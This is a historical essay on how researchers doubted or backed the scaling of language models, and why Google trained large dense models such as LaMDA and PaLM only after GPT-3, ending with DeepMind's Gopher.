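The most discussed argument came from two linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which concerns something outside language. On their account, understanding an expression means working out that intent. They argue that form alone does not contain enough information to recover this relation, so a language model, which is trained only on form, cannot learn meaning from any amount of text.

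Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being caught, because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 roughly the same question, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

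In a stricter version, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub and must then predict a program's output. Bender and Koller's point was that this is plainly unfair to the model, because the code does not include what happens when a computer runs it. Colleagues objected that GitHub's code does include unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller accepted this, but said that a learner able to recognize and interpret such tests would have access to more than form.

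Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that as a model improves, its remaining errors become subtler. This directly challenges Bender and Koller's premise about information, because some of those errors concern the world. A model that assigns a high probability to ice cream melting in a freezer will predict some sentences badly until it learns how freezers work. Bender and Koller's reply to arguments of this type was that people constantly form new intents, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorize infinitely many exchanges. But that assumes the octopus can only memorize, whereas Gwern thought learning the general rule would eventually become a more efficient way to predict text. A thought experiment cannot settle this central disagreement.

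nostalgebraist took a position in between that would have mattered more to a company. In a 2021 draft, the blogger agreed that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities, but doubted that any affordable increase in size would bring models much closer to it. The abilities people care about might depend on the last tiny reduction in loss. Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", automating routine writing without being any smarter than GPT-2.

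Later models give sensible advice about bears and correctly predict what many programs will do, so scale overcame the practical failures in these examples. But most of these models also learn from images, human ratings or the results of running code, so they do not directly test the claim about learning from form alone. Bender and Koller had already allowed that large language models "may well end up being important components" of a full solution.

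The paper was popular in its field. In July 2020 it won the award for best paper on that year's theme at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main NLP conference (ACL, 2020). Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, answered it at length in a blog post, *To Dissect an Octopus*, which traces the dispute to a 2018 Twitter discussion.

### Data and reliability

In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), Tal Linzen objected that public rankings of language models ignored how much text each model had used, so a design that learned well from tens of millions of words could not win. His goal was a machine that learns language as efficiently as a person and applies it as consistently. A person hears and reads fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, whereas Google trained BERT on 3.3 billion words in 2018 and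 T5 on about 130 billion a year later. T5 scored 88.9 on the SuperGLUE tests, more than 20 points above BERT and just below untrained human annotators. Linzen attributed T5's gain over BERT mainly to scale, not to new ideas about modelling.

He also thought the scores overstated the models' abilities, because the test questions came from the same source as the examples used for fine-tuning. Crowd workers asked to write a sentence contradicting another often just added "not", and models learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. One fine-tuned version of BERT was likely to conclude from "the detective followed the suspect" that the suspect had followed the detective.

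All of this is compatible with larger models continuing to improve. Linzen granted that they had "considerable value in applications", and his own figures are good evidence that scale was raising scores. He asked for models that need little instruction for each new task, and the GPT-3 paper, published the same month, reported progress on that. Brown and colleagues gave the same reason, that people can pick up a language task from a few examples. But GPT-3 did it after training on over a thousand times more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Leading models now make far fewer errors of the detective kind and need no examples for most tasks, though they have trained on trillions of tokens, which is even further from the amount of language a child learns from.

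Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, came closer to claiming that scale does not work. In 2018 he told the New York Times that such systems were "a really long way from truly understanding running prose", which Bender and Koller quoted as an example of appropriate caution. In August 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on short everyday stories. When a person in one story added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drank it, GPT-3 continued that the person was now dead. Marcus and Davis argued that a system that learns how words go together rather than how the world works will be fluent but unreliable, and that more data would not fix this.

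Readers could also judge the same errors against the trend. Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in machines, recalled that GPT-2's common-sense knowledge had been close to useless, while GPT-3's was about two-thirds good. Today's models rarely make mistakes like the one about the juice, but they still sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence. Marcus therefore underestimated how much scale would help, but he was right that scale alone would not make models fully reliable.

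### Cost and harm

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models could be too big, but did not predict that scaling would fail. They wrote that transformers had kept benefiting from larger designs and more data, and they expected models to keep growing for as long as this improved performance.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" objected to scale partly because of the energy it used. The paper cited an estimate that training a Transformer together with an automated search for the best design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. It argued that the benefits went mostly to well-off English speakers, while climate change was hurting people in places like the Maldives and Sudan first. It also argued that a larger collection of training text was not necessarily more representative.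 GPT-2's came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. The paper advised developers to collect only as much text as they could document. It also raised the concern that research effort might be wasted. About 26 percent of the papers it sampled from three leading NLP conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and it doubted that beating one test after another brought anyone closer to machines that understand language.

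The energy figure is easy to misread because it covers a search that involved far more computation than a single training run. Training a basic version of BERT took roughly the energy of one flight across the United States. More efficient chips and cleaner electricity would also weaken this part of the argument, though the total energy used for AI has since grown enormously. The objection about wasted effort now looks weakest, since large language models became the basis of nearly all general-purpose language software. What to do about unrepresentative data and unequal burdens is a question of values that better models do not resolve. An executive who did not share the paper's values would have found no reason in it to expect a poor return on investment.

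### What language researchers remember

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about this period. They spoke after ChatGPT's release, so hindsight may have shaped their memories, but several recalled being wrong, which they had little reason to invent.

The doubts started before anyone built a very large model. Thomas McCoy recalled that his research team decided in the summer of 2017 that Transformers were "clearly just a flash in the pan". After BERT, according to Sam Bowman, then at New York University, researchers usually assumed that Transformers would not get much better without new breakthroughs. Bowman helped run a public ranking of language models and checked the submitted results. He noticed that more and more of the improvement came from "old or simple ideas scaled up", and concluded that scale would largely decide how far the technology went.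 Bowman was excited by this trend, while Michael noticed it too but found it uninteresting. So at least two researchers had learned from BERT and its successors, before GPT-3, that scale worked.

GPT-3 changed some minds quickly once people could use it. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his group that it had memorized its answers, but after giving it logic questions he had to admit that it was "much more than a party trick". Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. McCoy says everyone had read the GPT-3 paper and was gossiping about it. Gwern said the paper met with remarkably little interest, but he was describing the first public reactions, while Potts and Callison-Burch were describing what happened when they got access to the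 model.

Researchers who were impressed by large models did not necessarily want to work with them. Bowman recalled that colleagues long frowned on studies mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private product that researchers had to pay to use. Anna Rogers considered making another test for such models but dropped the idea because the result would be "product testing for free". A researcher could hold these objections to scale as science and still believe that it works.

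### The best-paper award

GPT-3 had a warmer reception at NeurIPS, a leading conference for machine learning as a whole. The conference accepted 1,898 of 9,467 submissions in 2020, and the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, was one of three to win the best-paper award (NeurIPS, 2020). Members of a five-person committee read the 30 submissions with the highest review scores, picked nine, and ranked those (NeurIPS, 2020). They called GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples "a very surprising result" and praised the paper's discussion of the model's social effects.

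Although the paper by Brown and colleagues won a prize, its four reviewers disagreed about its merits. One called the work seminal, promised to fight for it and recommended it for the award. Another found the gains not very surprising for a model with so much more data and computing power, and complained of a "lack of scientific contributions" beyond making GPT-2 larger, but still thought the paper worth accepting. A third pointed out that only a few rich laboratories could reproduce the result.

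The award shows that a respected part of the AI community thought GPT-3 was important within months. It is weaker evidence that they believed the scaling hypothesis, because the committee praised a result and did not call for a model a hundred times larger. The award also came too late to explain the earliest response from a rival, since DeepMind had started training Gopher the month before the conference.

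### The survey of 2022

The best measurement of opinion in the field comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman, Bowman and colleagues, 2022), a survey run in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and half a year before ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The published results cover only these 327, about 5 percent of the 6,323 researchers who qualified.

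The survey's statement about scale was deliberately strong. Respondents were asked whether existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17 percent agreed or weakly agreed. On average, respondents had expected 47 percent to agree, the largest such error in the survey.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
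|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on scores in standard tests | 88% | 65% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure, such as syntax | 50% | 31–38% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
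| The field should make more use of insights from neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

Part of the gap on scaling may come from guesswork. Respondents chose among five ranges, such as 0 to 20 percent, and the survey team averaged the midpoints. Random choices would have averaged 50 percent, close to the 47 percent the team found, and individual predictions did vary widely. But guesswork cannot explain the predictions about linguistic structure. Half of the respondents thought it necessary, so random guesses would have been about right on average. The predictions were 12 to 19 points too low, which shows that researchers did overestimate their colleagues' enthusiasm for scale.

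These respondents overestimated support for a strong form of the scaling hypothesis almost threefold, even though they knew the field from the inside, attended its conferences and mostly followed it on Twitter. Enthusiasts may have been louder, or a run of famous large models may have made their view look like the consensus. Outsiders who judge the idea's spread from press coverage, citations or someone's memory that "everyone knew" are likely to do no better. Gwern's 2020 judgement that the hypothesis was unpopular fits the survey much better than the field's own impression does.

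The wording of the questions matters as much as the misperception. In the same survey, 57 percent agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. A researcher could agree with that, expect much more from larger models and still reject the statement that scale could solve practically any problem. Either a sixth of the field or more than half of it accepted something like the scaling hypothesis in 2022, depending on the question.

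The sample is not quite representative either. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but 35 percent of the association's members, and 37 percent of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. Americans were about twice as likely as Europeans to think that text-only models could understand language, and people who thought so tended to be more optimistic about scale. A more representative sample might therefore have been even more sceptical, although Chinese researchers were also underrepresented and their views could have moved the result in either direction.

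Later systems are not a clean test of the strong scaling claim, because developers added new training methods as well as computing power. They are stronger evidence against the belief that language systems need explicit linguistic structure, since the leading models work without it.

### Whether academic doubt delayed anyone

Companies did not need the field's approval. Academics knew they had neither the chips to build a rival to GPT-3 nor any power to stop companies from building such models. In the survey, 82 percent expected industry to produce the most-cited work of the next ten years, and 74 percent thought private firms had too much influence. The people who scaled up models, such as the physicist Kaplan, had never been close to academic NLP. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that the field saw such people as outsiders and that the two groups did not talk much. This distance probably helped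 OpenAI, whose leaders had fewer colleagues telling them they were on the wrong track.

Academic doubts could more plausibly have mattered through hiring. Google, Microsoft and Facebook recruited many of their language researchers from this field, and 22 percent of the survey's respondents worked in industry. If the people who advised executives about language models had learned the same assumptions at the same conferences, several companies could have held back for the same reason, making a long delay more likely. There is no direct evidence of how often this happened, and people in industry may have been less hostile to scale than professors were. Fewer of them worried about the influence of private firms (58 percent, against 82 percent in academia).

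The limited evidence from inside a large company suggests that a competitor's example could outweigh linguists' doubts about meaning. Bender recalled that Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, asked her for papers on the downsides of ever larger models because people around Gebru kept saying, "OpenAI's is bigger. We've got to make ours bigger." This is a second-hand account from years later, and it does not show what Google's executives decided.

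Organizations closer to academia changed course only after ChatGPT, prompted by a product everybody could see rather than a new argument about scaling. Nazneen Rajani, then at Hugging Face, said that within days of a December 2022 conference her manager told her the company had dismissed part of its research team and that the rest would have to build or adapt large models. Before that, people there had mostly chosen their own research. Iz Beltagy, a lead researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, said the institute also began planning its own large models right after ChatGPT.

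Without OpenAI's originators, academic NLP would have been unlikely to produce a replacement for GPT-3. Even after GPT-3 came out, 72 percent of the field's researchers thought there was already too much emphasis on scale. But scale still raised a model's place in the field's rankings, which gave companies that wanted to lead them a reason to keep scaling up. Between BERT and T5, the amount of training text behind the top scores grew about fortyfold in a year, while most of the field was hoping for better ideas.

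## Google's path from the Transformer to PaLM

Google had more of what GPT-3 required than any other company. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, it designed its own AI chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), and one of its best-known engineers had been arguing for much larger language models since at least 2018. But Google did not describe a dense language model in GPT-3's class until January 2022 (not counting DeepMind, which its parent company then ran separately). A common explanation is that Google had the idea of scaling but was not committed to it. If so, its researchers had little left to discover, and any delay without OpenAI's originators would have depended on how long Google kept running its research the same way.

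### Size and spending

The table covers Google's main language and translation models outside DeepMind. Most of the compute figures for 2019 to 2021 come from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, a 2021 Google paper by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues. The BERT figure is OpenAI's estimate, and the Transformer figure comes from Vaswani and colleagues. The GNMT figure is a rough estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The LaMDA figure is calculated from the number of chips Google used and how long they ran, and the PaLM figure from the 6 × N × D rule.

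| Model | Published | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | September 2016 | About 280 million | 6.9E+21 | Translation |
| Mixture-of-experts network | January 2017 | Up to 137 billion, sparse | No total published | Research on language modelling and translation |
| Transformer, larger version | June 2017 | 213 million | 2.3E+19 | Translation |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | About 345 million | 5.3E+20 | Fine-tuning for language tasks |
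| T5, largest version | October 2019 | 11 billion | 4.1E+22 | Fine-tuning for any text task |
| Meena | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | 1.1E+23 | Conversation |
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion, sparse | 1.3E+22 | Translation |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion, sparse | 8.2E+22 | Fine-tuning for any text task |
| LaMDA | January 2022 (announced May 2021) | 137 billion | 3.6E+23 | Conversation |
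| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 2.5E+24 | General |

Among these models, more parameters did not always mean more training compute. Switch Transformer had about 600 times as many parameters as Meena but took less compute to train. In early 2021, Google had not yet used as much compute to train any single language model as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, although parameter counts alone would have suggested that Google was far ahead.

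Google was willing to spend heavily on one network even before the Transformer. In 2016 it put GNMT, a recurrent network, into Google Translate. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the production version took over 300 times as much compute as was typical for language systems then, and more than OpenAI used for GPT-2 over two years later. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, and the version in the research paper took far less. Google could see the benefit in advance, because a better translation system would go straight to the users of an existing product.

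Noam Shazeer, who went on to co-invent the Transformer, led the team that developed the mixture-of-experts network. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), they placed a layer with thousands of experts between the layers of a recurrent network. On 100 billion words of news, the results improved up to 68 billion parameters but worsened at 137 billion. At 68 billion, the perplexity was 39 percent lower than that of an ordinary network that did the same amount of arithmetic per word. Shazeer, Google's most determined advocate of larger models, had thus started by looking for a way to add parameters but, as he later put it, "not more computation".

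T5 is the best evidence that the idea of scaling was familiar at Google before GPT-3. Colin Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They treated every task as reading text and writing text, so that a single design could handle them all. They also tested ways to use four times as much compute, and found that larger models and longer training both helped. They cited Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, called it "unsurprising but important" that larger models tended to do better, and thought that further scaling might remain promising.

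But Raffel and colleagues also discussed the inconvenience of large models and recommended research into getting better results from models that need less compute. They fitted no formula that a manager could have used to predict how well a model ten times larger would perform. Google did not publish a dense language model at least ten times the size of T5 until LaMDA, more than two years later.

### The 2018 proposal

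Shazeer had asked for a much larger model a year before T5. In *Hot Chips Keynote*, Shazeer (2025) showed chip designers some of his slides from 2018. They included samples of articles on Abraham Lincoln written by Transformers trained on Wikipedia without its Lincoln article. The model with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as a "voodoo activist". The one with 5 billion wrote a convincing encyclopedia entry about a lawyer and politician, though it got his birthday wrong and listed him as the nineteenth president instead of the sixteenth.

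The slides then went through three common reasons for keeping language models small. Large models learned their training examples too specifically, which Shazeer blamed on training sets that were too small, since the web had trillions of words. They were too big for the memory of one chip, which his team had addressed with Mesh-TensorFlow, a program for splitting a network across many chips. They were also slow to train, and for this he estimated the cost of a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens:

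6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²² FLOP

OpenAI used the same rule in 2020, and the total is about a fifth of the operations needed to train GPT-3. To finish in a week, a machine would need to perform about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The next slide read "So build a supercomputer". One of Google's cloud TPUs managed about 10¹⁴ operations per second and rented for $1.35 an hour, so a thousand of them could have finished in a week for about $230,000 if they worked together efficiently.

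In 2025 Shazeer followed these slides with one that read "I Told You So". People seldom present their failed forecasts at conferences, so the talk does not show how many other proposals Google's managers were hearing at the time. But the Mesh-TensorFlow paper, published in November 2018, confirms that the 5-billion-parameter model existed. It was more than three times the size of GPT-2, which came out three months later and is often taken as the starting point for the growth of dense language models. Measured from Google's model instead, the largest dense language models grew only about three and a half times in the fifteen months to February 2020, when Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model. By that measure, GPT-3 broke with the trend much more sharply than it seems to when GPT-2 is the starting point.

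The proposal owed something to OpenAI. In his slides, Shazeer credited Radford and his co-authors, whose first GPT had appeared in June 2018, with the plan of pretraining on web text and then fine-tuning for many tasks. Radford was not one of Anthropic's founders, so Shazeer could have made the same proposal if those founders had never worked at OpenAI. If OpenAI had never existed, he would have lacked this example, but he had been working on language models since 2015 and thought predicting the next word was the best problem in AI.

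The slides had no measured scaling law. They gave a precise cost for the larger model but illustrated its benefit only with two samples about Lincoln. An executive could see that the larger model wrote better, but not how much better a model with 100 billion parameters would be. Kaplan and colleagues answered that question in January 2020, at least for the loss.

### Meena

By then Google had already paid for a run almost twice as large as the one Shazeer proposed. Daniel De Freitas and his colleagues trained the chatbot Meena on 1,024 TPU chips for 30 days. Patterson and colleagues date the run to December 2019, before OpenAI had published its scaling laws or GPT-3. Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models for the research organization Rethink Priorities, estimates Meena's training compute at 1.1E+23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's. At the same speed, those chips could have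 done all the computation for GPT-3 in about 84 days.

Meena is therefore the hardest case for anyone who thinks that only OpenAI was willing to spend on this scale. It had only 2.6 billion parameters, though, and learned from 61 billion tokens of public conversations on social media. The 6 × N × D rule gives an idea of where the computation went:

D ≈ 1.12 × 10²³ / (6 × 2.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.2 × 10¹² tokens

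Meena's seven trillion training tokens amounted to more than a hundred passes through the same conversations. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that the first few repetitions of a text are almost as good as new text, but further ones soon add very little. With GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of varied text, the same compute could have trained a model with about 60 billion parameters. Under OpenAI's formula, published in the same month as Meena, the best size for that compute would have been well over 100 billion. Even by DeepMind's 2022 estimate, which yields smaller models, Meena should have been roughly ten times larger.

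Cottier calls a model GPT-3-like if it is dense, predicts text, took at least 1E+23 FLOP to train, and had enough training data to roughly follow known scaling laws. Meena meets the compute threshold but is not one of the nine models that Cottier counts as GPT-3-like. In *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier explains that the threshold is a proxy for how powerful a model is, but a flawed one, because a developer can waste any amount of compute. Meena is a good example, since Google used nearly as much compute to train it as a small GPT-3 would have needed and got only a chatbot.

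Meena was a good chatbot for its time. Human judges rated how often its replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. The full version scored 79 percent, compared with 86 percent for people and 56 percent for the best of the other chatbots. The team also found that versions with lower perplexity reliably got better ratings. This gave them a practical reason to keep lowering perplexity, and they listed more compute among the ways to do so. Google's announcement said that Meena had 1.7 times the parameters of GPT-2 and was trained on 8.5 times the data. Google was already measuring such models against OpenAI's, although training GPT-2 had taken only a small fraction of the computation used for Meena.

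According to a 2024 report in the Wall Street Journal, Shazeer circulated a memo called "Meena Eats the World", in which he predicted that the technology behind the Meena chatbot could replace Google's search engine. Google decided not to release Meena. According to NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*, Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and Google brought Shazeer back three years later in a $2.7 billion deal.

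We can judge whether Meena was a commitment to scale by what Google did next. Its successor, LaMDA, had 53 times as many parameters but took only about three times as much compute. LaMDA came after the scaling-laws paper and GPT-3, both of which favoured large models trained on comparatively little text. From Meena to LaMDA, Google changed how it split compute between model size and training text far more than it changed the total. In early 2020, Google could already get a training run approved that used nearly as much compute as GPT-3, but it had not decided to use such a run for a large general model, and it had no published estimate of the gain from one.

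### Chips shared out by credit

David Luan gave the best-known explanation for why Google did not train GPT-3. He joined OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee, ran its engineering for more than two years, and then led Google's work on language models for about a year before starting his own company in January 2022. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he said he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3. Google had the chips and the inventors of the technology, and Shazeer had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model. Luan assumed OpenAI was duplicating Shazeer's work and that Google would probably finish first.

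When Luan arrived at Google, he found out why it had not. Google Brain had what he called the "Brain Credit Marketplace". Each researcher had a credit, and supply and demand determined how many chips it bought. To run a giant job, you "had to convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues ...". Luan thought Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs, in which case "they would have destroyed us".

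Luan did not work at Google until after GPT-3, so he inferred what had happened there in 2019 from how it worked about a year later. He was also running a start-up when he told the story, and founders tend to credit focus for their successes. But Shazeer has confirmed how the system worked. He told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025) that everyone had one credit and people could pool their credits, and he likened this to a universal basic income of chips.

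Shazeer defended the system, however. When managers allocate chips, he said, every group has an incentive to report that its work is going well and deserves more of them. A researcher with a guaranteed share can admit that an idea has failed and try another, and he thought Google Brain had been good at this. His defence carries some weight because the system would have hindered him more than almost anyone else. Eight people created the Transformer, and it needed one machine for a few days, so an organization that backs many small experiments was well suited to producing it but poorly suited to producing GPT-3.

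Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research for much of this period, is more critical. When Latent Space put Luan's explanation to him in February 2026, he said he would "somewhat agree". He had once written a one-page memo arguing that Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". It had separate teams for language models and for models that also handled images, and DeepMind had its own versions of both. This spread the best researchers, as well as the chips, over competing projects. The memo led Google to combine the efforts in Gemini, its current family of models.

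One of the DeepMind models that Dean mentioned, Flamingo, dates from the spring of 2022, so Google's resources were still divided when PaLM came out. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Oriol Vinyals, who was leading Gemini with Dean and Shazeer when interviewed, recalled that the project began in early 2023. That was just after ChatGPT and almost three years after the GPT-3 paper. If a commitment to scale means putting a large share of a company's chips and staff into one line of much larger models, Google did not fully commit until then.

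Dean and Shazeer were responsible for Gemini when they gave these interviews, so they had a reason to speak well of pooling. Both have since left that role. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Shazeer moved to OpenAI in June 2026, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that Dean was leaving to form a start-up.

### Whether the credits are enough of an explanation

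Meena, a Google chatbot, is evidence against Luan's account. In 2019 a team at Google got 1,024 chips for a month to train it, either by pooling credits or by special permission. Another team got 512 chips for 20 days to train T5. If researchers could get that many chips for a chatbot, the credit system alone did not rule out a large general model.

Google used computing power on roughly the same scale as OpenAI but divided it among several projects. T5, Meena, GShard and Switch Transformer together took about 2.5E+23 FLOP, according to figures from Patterson and colleagues, which is about four fifths of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 alone. The four projects had different designs and mostly different purposes, and none of them could use the chips that had gone to the others.

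Cottier has a different explanation. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he argues that Google and DeepMind were held back because they didn't know how useful GPT-3-like models were, or how predictably language models improved with scale. On this view, Google lacked part of the scaling idea as well as the commitment to act on it.

Dean's memories of Meena partly support Cottier. He told Patel that many Google employees enjoyed chatting with it over lunch during the pandemic. But the company looked at it "from a search perspective", and a search engine has to be right nearly all the time. Meena made things up and could be offensive. Dean said Google "didn't quite appreciate" how useful such models could be for things nobody would ask a search engine, such as drafting a letter to a vet. He was explaining why Google had not released a chatbot earlier,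 which is a different decision from training a larger model, but a company that sees no use for a model has little reason to pay for one a hundred times larger.

Google's leaders did believe in large networks. Dean has favoured them since the early days of Google Brain, when his team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network about 50 times larger than any before it. The network learned to detect cats in video frames without anyone telling it what a cat was. He took this as a sign that Google should keep scaling up, which was part of the reason Google designed its TPUs. But he and his colleagues applied the lesson to speech, images, translation and search at once, and a general belief in larger networks gave them no particular reason to concentrate resources on text prediction.

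The two explanations also reinforce each other. Under the credit system, Shazeer had to convince some twenty colleagues to give up their own projects for his, rather than one executive who allocated the chips. Many language researchers doubted that scale was the way forward, so letting each researcher decide made that support hard to get. If everyone at Google Brain had agreed with him, he could have collected the credits easily. OpenAI also had plenty of sceptics in 2019, and even Dario Amodei gave scaling only even odds, but the project there needed the support of just a few people.

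It is roughly true that Google believed larger models work better but did not commit to the idea. Few people there seem to have held the strong scaling hypothesis, which would have justified putting everything into one text predictor. Asked whether Google regretted publishing the Transformer, Shazeer told Patel that "probably we did need to see the size of the opportunity", and that other companies' work often revealed it. The remark was casual and made years later, but it comes from the person at Google who least needed convincing, and it suggests that his colleagues would have moved more slowly without a competitor.

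### From GShard to PaLM

GShard appeared a month after the GPT-3 paper, but Google had trained it in April 2020. It therefore shows that, without GPT-3 as an example, Google was scaling up parameters quickly but compute slowly. Dmitry Lepikhin and colleagues built a mixture-of-experts Transformer that translated a hundred languages into English, and the 600-billion-parameter version took about four days to train. They were extending Shazeer's 2017 work and Google's long investment in translation.

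OpenAI influenced the next model. William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer wrote in *Switch Transformers* (2021) that Kaplan and colleagues had exhaustively studied the benefits of scale and recommended large models trained on relatively little data. "Heeding these results", they looked for a way to add parameters without adding computation. They used OpenAI's law to support Google's existing preference for sparse models. The trillion-parameter model that had worried Luan arrived eight months after the GPT-3 paper and took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute.

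LaMDA was Google's first dense model in GPT-3's class. In October 2021, a few months after announcing LaMDA, Google introduced Pathways, a plan for what Dean called "a next-generation AI architecture". According to AIwire (2022), he wanted to train one model to do thousands or millions of things and to combine its skills when learning new ones. The model was to be sparse and to handle images and sound as well as text. Pathways was also the name of the software for running such a model on very large numbers of chips.

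PaLM, the first large model that Google trained with this software, was dense and handled only text. It learned from 780 billion tokens, according to Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022), which gives

6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about eight times as much as GPT-3. Google used 6,144 TPU chips in two separate groups, more than it had ever used for one training run. Compared with Meena, its largest dense run had grown more than twentyfold in a little over two years, and most of that growth came between LaMDA and PaLM.

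Narang and Chowdhery reported that PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 standard English tasks when each model was given a few examples. On 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests contributed by many researchers, PaLM scored higher than the average person when given five examples. Its performance there rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, with no sign of levelling off.

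PaLM's most striking result was in arithmetic. It solved 58 percent of GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, after seeing eight worked examples that spelled out the intermediate steps. The previous record of 55 percent belonged to a version of GPT-3 that had been trained on 7,500 practice problems and could use a calculator and a separate program that checked its answers. Children aged 9 to 12 average about 60 percent. PaLM also matched a version of OpenAI's programming model Codex after training on a fiftieth as much Python code. Abilities like these justify the expense of a general model, and Google could not have discovered them through its translation systems.

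In their announcement, Narang and Chowdhery credited GPT-3 with first showing that a large language model could learn tasks from a few examples. They described PaLM's design as a "well-established recipe", a dense Transformer that predicts the next token. OpenAI was using this recipe in 2020, when Google preferred sparse models and models with a separate part for reading the input. They also presented PaLM as a milestone towards the Pathways plan and a demonstration of the new software. Google thus had its own reason to train a very large model, but it followed OpenAI in the model's design.

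### The people behind PaLM

Some of PaLM's contributors had learned to scale language models at OpenAI. The announcement's acknowledgments include Luan, who had worked on GPT-2 and led OpenAI's engineers; Rewon Child, who had worked on the code for OpenAI's scaling-laws paper and co-written the GPT-3 paper; and Vedant Misra, another former OpenAI researcher. Luan had left Google by January 2022, so the project must have been under way in 2021, when people with first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's methods were at Google to advise on it.

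Luan told Latent Space that people gain "hard won knowledge" by working at the largest scales, much of it unpublished and difficult to put into an academic paper. Google had already gained plenty of this knowledge from Mesh-TensorFlow, T5 and Meena, and its engineers could have built PaLM without three recruits from OpenAI. The recruits may have had more influence on what Google chose to build. Google put a former OpenAI manager in charge of its language-model work soon after GPT-3, which suggests that its leaders wanted to learn from OpenAI's approach.

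PaLM is very weak evidence that Google would have committed to scale independently, because it came almost two years after GPT-3, used the same basic design, and had some of the same people working on it. T5, Meena and Shazeer's proposal are much better evidence, because all three predate the scaling-laws paper. They make it likely that Google would eventually have trained a dense model of GPT-3's size, but none had led to one by the time OpenAI published.

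However, OpenAI's influence on PaLM did not necessarily come from Anthropic's founders, since Luan, Child and Misra were not among them. If only the founders had been missing, all three might still have worked on large models at OpenAI and then moved to Google. If OpenAI had never existed, Child could have gone straight from Baidu to Google, as Narang did after co-writing Baidu's scaling paper. Google would then have had more people who had seen the scaling curves first-hand, but they would all still have had to persuade twenty colleagues.

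## DeepMind's Gopher and how independent it was

DeepMind used Google's chips but ran its own research, and it trained a very large dense model before Google's other teams did. Their largest dense language model published in 2019 was T5, with 11 billion parameters. DeepMind started training Gopher, which had 280 billion, in November 2020. Rethink Priorities dates the finished model to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and found no earlier model that was better than GPT-3. Gopher is therefore the best candidate for a large model that would have existed without OpenAI's example.

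### What DeepMind built

Rae and colleagues trained six models, the smallest with 44 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Training used about an eighth of a collection of 2.35 billion documents. Web pages made up nearly three fifths of the training text, and books more than a quarter. OpenAI had selected web pages for GPT-3 by how closely they resembled trusted sources. DeepMind instead used simple rules, such as discarding repetitive pages, partly because OpenAI's method might remove some dialects and styles of writing. Training took 920 hours on 4,096 chips, about five times the chip time used for Google's chatbot Meena.

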